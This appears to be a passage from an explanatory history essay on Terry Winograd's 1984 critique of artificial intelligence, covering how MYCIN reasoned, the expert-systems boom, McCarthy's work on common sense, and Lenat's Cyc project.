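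Winograd sounded more worried in his October 2025 talk, *What's up with AI* (Winograd, 2025). He said that the argument over whether AI will save the world or end it distracts from problems that already exist, including income inequality, surveillance, loss of trust in institutions and the replacement of human relationships. He also listed "abandoning responsibility", which recalls his remark to Le Monde in 1983 that a person who lets a computer make all the decisions is still responsible for them.

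## How did the article differ from the optimism about expert systems?

When Winograd's article appeared, companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to problems in a narrow field. Bolter (1984), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave medical diagnosis, the search for oil and the identification of organic compounds as examples. Many promoters of these programs expected machines to reason about more subjects as people gave them more knowledge. Winograd doubted that this would work for the everyday knowledge on which language depends.

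### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on blood infections and meningitis. The journalist George Johnson (1984), in *The State of the Art*, quoted one of its rules, which has three conditions:

- the infection is a primary bacteremia, meaning bacteria in the blood that did not spread from a known infection elsewhere
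- the culture came from a part of the body that is normally sterile
- the bacteria probably entered through the gastrointestinal tract

If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence" that the organism is bacteroides, a common gut bacterium. The program represented "suggestive evidence" as the rule's certainty factor, which was 0.7 on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

MYCIN worked backwards from the question it had to answer. To identify an organism, it found every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked the rule's conditions. Some conditions, such as the type of infection, were themselves conclusions of other rules, so it ran those rules first. When no rule could settle a condition, it prompted the doctor for the information. The doctor could ask why the information was needed, and MYCIN would display the rule it was working on, much as SHRDLU answered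 "why" by moving up its tree of goals.

Suppose the first two conditions are certain and the third has a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN would multiply the lowest of the three figures by the rule's factor, giving 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If another rule supported bacteroides at 0.4, the program would reduce the remaining doubt by that fraction, giving 0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56), or about 0.74. Specialists set the certainty factors by judgment rather than from measured frequencies.

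This worked well within its field. In a study Victor Yu and colleagues published in 1979, outside specialists evaluated treatment recommendations for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had made them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, a higher share than for any of the five Stanford faculty members in the comparison.

But MYCIN had no model of the human body or of how its organs interact. John McCarthy gave an example in his paper *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would have died of cholera long before then. McCarthy assumed that a doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so the program's safety depended on the doctor's knowledge.

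### The optimists' case

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, did more than any other researcher to bring expert systems to market, co-founding two companies to do it. He believed AI researchers had spent too long on simplified problems, and once told an audience at Carnegie-Mellon University, "You people are working on toy problems." Researchers usually simplify a problem to expose its principles, but Feigenbaum thought the details they left out were essential. SHRDLU's table of blocks was a toy problem in this sense, while MYCIN's rules contained the details that specialists use.

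Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck made the optimistic case to the public in their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*. Japan had begun a ten-year national project to build computers that would reason from large stores of knowledge, and they wanted the United States to respond with an effort on the scale of the moon landing. In an extract that Creative Computing (1984) printed a month before Winograd's article, they wrote that AI had begun to produce machines that "in some limited sense, reason", and that information technology was halving in price and doubling in power every two years on average.

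They expected much more than the word "limited" suggests. They thought the burden of producing the world's future knowledge would pass "from human heads to machine artifacts". They imagined a robot that kept an old person company and never tired of the same stories, and a newspaper that worked out its reader's interests by watching what made them laugh. Chatbots and personalised news feeds now do much of this, though they learn from data rather than depending on rules taken from experts.

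Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written ELIZA, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He agreed that computers had made progress with written language, and with some spoken words in tightly controlled settings. But he thought that believing in unlimited AI required assuming that people can put all human knowledge into words, and he denied that they can. He also objected to the companion robot on moral grounds, because its makers would program it to lie to lonely people about enjoying their company.

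Nilsson (1983) made a more theoretical case in *Artificial Intelligence Prepares for 2001*, his presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He wanted to base AI on declarative knowledge, meaning facts stated separately from any particular use of them. A program could use the statement "rivers do not buy things" to translate a sentence, answer a question or reject a plan. SHRDLU's entry for "pick up", by contrast, was a procedure for moving an arm.

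Nilsson also proposed "semantic attachments", which link symbols to specialised procedures and data. A program that needs to know which of two numbers is larger can then run an arithmetic routine instead of deducing the answer from axioms. He acknowledged several challenges to this approach. To stimulate research, he suggested building a "computer individual" that would go on existing, whereas most programs started afresh with each problem.

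Douglas Lenat's *Computer Software for Intelligent Systems* (1984) appeared in the same issue as Winograd's article. According to its summary, the key to solving problems intelligently is to reduce random search, and programs must draw on the same "underlying sources of power" as people. MYCIN's rules reduced search by directing it to the likely organisms. Lenat's best-known program, the Automated Mathematician, used rules of thumb to look for interesting concepts. It rediscovered addition, multiplication and prime numbers after running unattended for several nights.

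### The 1984 convention in Austin

Johnson reported on the AAAI's 1984 convention in Austin, Texas. It drew more than 3,000 people, compared with about 800 at the first one in 1980, and two thirds of the 1984 attendees came from outside academia. One company announced in its brochure, "We've built a better brain", and pointed out that expert systems don't get sick or resign. The association handed out bumper stickers reading "AI: It's for Real".

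Some of the products were useful. Feigenbaum's company Teknowledge had helped the French oil company Elf Aquitaine build a system that advised on retrieving broken drill bits, a rare and expensive skill. In a promotional film, one of the specialists who supplied its knowledge said that it "thinks like I do on my best days every day".

Products that dealt with language were more restricted. A company founded by Roger Schank of Yale sold programs that let employees question their firm's computer in English, as long as they used a limited vocabulary and certain sentence forms. These limits fit Winograd's account of what language software could do.

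Many of the scientists found the slogans embarrassing, and some already feared an "AI winter" in which disappointed customers and funders would withdraw. McCarthy, then the association's president, said progress had been slower than he had hoped. His presidential address was about common sense, which expert systems lacked.

### Would more knowledge have been enough?

McCarthy and Lenat agreed with Winograd that existing programs lacked common sense, but disagreed with him about whether people could supply it by writing down more knowledge.

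Johnson illustrated the difficulty with a program that deduces that a sparrow can fly from "all birds can fly" and "a sparrow is a bird". The sparrow may have a broken wing, or be newborn, dead or shut in a small box, and nobody could list every exception. McCarthy's solution was a new kind of logic in which a program assumes that a bird can fly until it has information to the contrary. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. McCarthy hoped that about ten thousand axioms would then be enough for common sense.

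Winograd's article pointed to a different obstacle. People use a "common-sense background" to tell which scripts, goals and strategies matter in a situation and how these affect one another, and Winograd thought this background was difficult to express formally. A script, an idea associated with Schank, is a stored outline of a familiar event, such as ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus quoted Winograd's passage in the essay that Informatica later reprinted.

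Suppose a story describes a man who leaves a restaurant without paying. He may be a thief, he may be escaping a fire, or he may own the place. A programmer could write a script for each case, but the program would still have to recognise which case the story described. McCarthy's logic would let a program abandon the theft script on learning of a fire, but it would not by itself make the program consider the possibility of a fire.

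Winograd had gone further in his January 1983 interview with Le Monde. Asked whether a robot could revise its own program to handle unforeseen situations, he replied that researchers were only beginning to build such devices, which were "not even as intelligent as bacteria". The difficulty was making the revisions relevant, since random changes would be worthless. He called the computer a tool, no more independent than a car or a television.

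One of McCarthy's colleagues wrote angrily in the same file that philosophy was "no substitute for experimental results". This was a fair objection to the word "never", since Winograd had no experiment that could establish it, but the optimists also had no experiment showing that common sense could be written down.

After Winograd and Flores published their book, McCarthy (1986) complained in *Winograd's vagueness* that they had presented hardly any attack on the rationalistic approach for him to answer. But he admitted that some of their examples were a problem for the formal methods AI had used so far, and he especially liked the question about water in the refrigerator. He thought a proper treatment would need much more elaborate non-monotonic reasoning, and perhaps a formal theory of contexts. McCarthy (1989) still regarded expressing common sense formally as an unfinished research problem,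 writing that it "has proved very difficult" but that far too few scientists were working on it.

### Winograd's later warnings

Winograd's best-known criticisms of expert systems came after the Scientific American article. In 1985 he joined Randall Davis, Stuart Dreyfus and Brian Cantwell Smith on the panel *Expert Systems: How Far Can They Go?* (Winograd, Davis and colleagues, 1985) at the main international AI conference. In an April 1987 talk, an early version of his essay on thinking machines, he called the successes of expert systems "isolated pinnacles" among prototypes and feasibility studies.

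That essay explains what he meant by "patchwork". Rationalists such as Descartes wanted to reason from self-evident truths, whereas the builders of expert systems collected small truths by interviewing specialists, consulting their own common sense and programming whatever seemed necessary, and they kept what appeared to work. Winograd thought the results could be useful but that nobody should mistake them for sound judgment.

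By about 1988 Winograd was also warning that the most "subtle and dangerous consequence" of patchwork rationality may be that it isolates experts from the unforeseen results of their decisions, as quoted in Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. A doctor can reconsider a treatment when the patient gets worse, but a specialist who has given rules to a programmer may never hear about the patients for whom those rules were wrong.

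Winograd was especially worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, nicknamed Star Wars. He was a founding member and later president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, according to Stanford University's *Terry Winograd*. Time described the group as opposing the military use of expert systems. Feigenbaum and McCorduck took almost the opposite view. They had written admiringly of Israel's destruction of 79 Syrian aircraft without losing any of its own. They credited this largely to people's skill in managing electronic warfare, and said computers could and would do that work in future.

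Winograd's example was a false alarm in the 1960s, when a warning system reported a Soviet attack because its programmer had not anticipated that its radar signals could bounce off the moon. A programmer can add a rule about the moon afterwards, but a missile shield might have to work the first time, and people would have only minutes to notice a mistake.

The moon incident involved a warning system that was not an expert system, so it is evidence about automated warning in general. Winograd also claimed that expert systems would greatly increase the potential for such errors. This is plausible for large collections of rules gathered separately, because it is hard to foresee how the rules will combine, but the incident does not show how much greater the risk would be.

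### What happened to the expert systems

Practitioners were also lowering expectations by 1986. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, contrasted the "unrealistic expectations" with the results of actual projects and proposed guidelines for choosing suitable applications. Daniel Bobrow wrote STUDENT and had worked with Winograd in the 1970s on KRL, a language for representing knowledge.

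One of the clearest successes was XCON, which the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used to check that customers' orders included all the necessary parts and that the parts would work together. The company estimated that XCON saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. The task suited rules because the company could describe its own components exactly. Even so, by 1987 the program had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers changed roughly half of them each year as products changed.

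The wider market declined in the late 1980s. Many companies had bought expensive computers designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language, but sales collapsed once cheaper general-purpose workstations could run the same programs. Customers also found that expert systems cost a lot to maintain and failed on cases their builders had not foreseen. Japan's project ended in the 1990s without producing machines that could converse and reason as its planners had hoped.

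Defenders of expert systems can reasonably say that the technique failed less badly than the industry did. The industry collapsed partly because of the price of the hardware, and programmers still use explicit rules to check tax returns, insurance claims and medical prescriptions. Critics can reply that these tasks are narrow and have a person or institution responsible for the rules, and that promoters in 1984 promised much more.

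### Lenat's attempt to write down common sense

Lenat began the most direct test of the optimists' position. At the Austin convention he announced that he was leaving Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium, where he started a project called Cyc. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argued that expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to fall back on when their rules failed. The project would supply that knowledge by encoding the contents of an encyclopedia and the common sense its writers assumed every reader had.

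One of the Cyc project's examples, taken from McCarthy, was "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of his death. To make the same inference, Cyc needed stored facts: that people react only to events they are aware of, that they must be alive to do so, and that news of famous people travels, especially to their enemies. When such facts did not explain a situation, the program was supposed to use more basic knowledge of physics and human motives.

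Lenat hoped that Cyc would also reason by analogy. If it had information about medicine and warfare, it could match an infection with an invasion and suggest a medical version of a military tactic. Analogies would help Cyc with new problems. They would also make entering knowledge faster, because people could copy and adapt existing entries.

The team soon encountered ambiguity, finding six possible meanings for the statement that grebes, a family of water birds, have small wings. For example, the wings might be short in absolute terms, shorter than those of other water birds, or, as intended, small for the size of the bird's body compared with other water birds. Cyc's language could represent all six meanings separately, but a person had to understand the sentence before choosing one. The language was similar to KRL, which Winograd had helped design.

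Lenat and colleagues made unusually specific forecasts. They expected the work to take about a decade. A one-volume encyclopedia has about 30,000 articles, most of them a paragraph long, and they estimated that at one paragraph per person per day the work would take about 150 person-years. Each article required dozens of new common-sense entries in 1985, but they guessed that after a few thousand articles this would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. They said they would have to rethink the entire project if they could not represent an example of each of about 400 kinds of article within a few years.

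The work took far longer, partly because its scope grew well beyond a desk encyclopedia. It moved to a separate company, Cycorp, in the 1990s, and Lenat continued it until his death in 2023. By 2017 Cyc contained roughly 24 million rules and assertions and had taken more than 1,000 person-years. Companies and government agencies used Cyc for particular tasks, but it never acquired the broad understanding that would have let it learn mainly by reading.

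Critics see this as strong evidence for Winograd's view that the background cannot all be made explicit. Lenat disagreed. In a 2023 paper with the psychologist Gary Marcus, he argued that explicit knowledge lets a program show every step of its reasoning, so that people can check it. He thought language models were fluent but untrustworthy, and proposed combining them with a system like Cyc, which could test their answers against its explicit knowledge.
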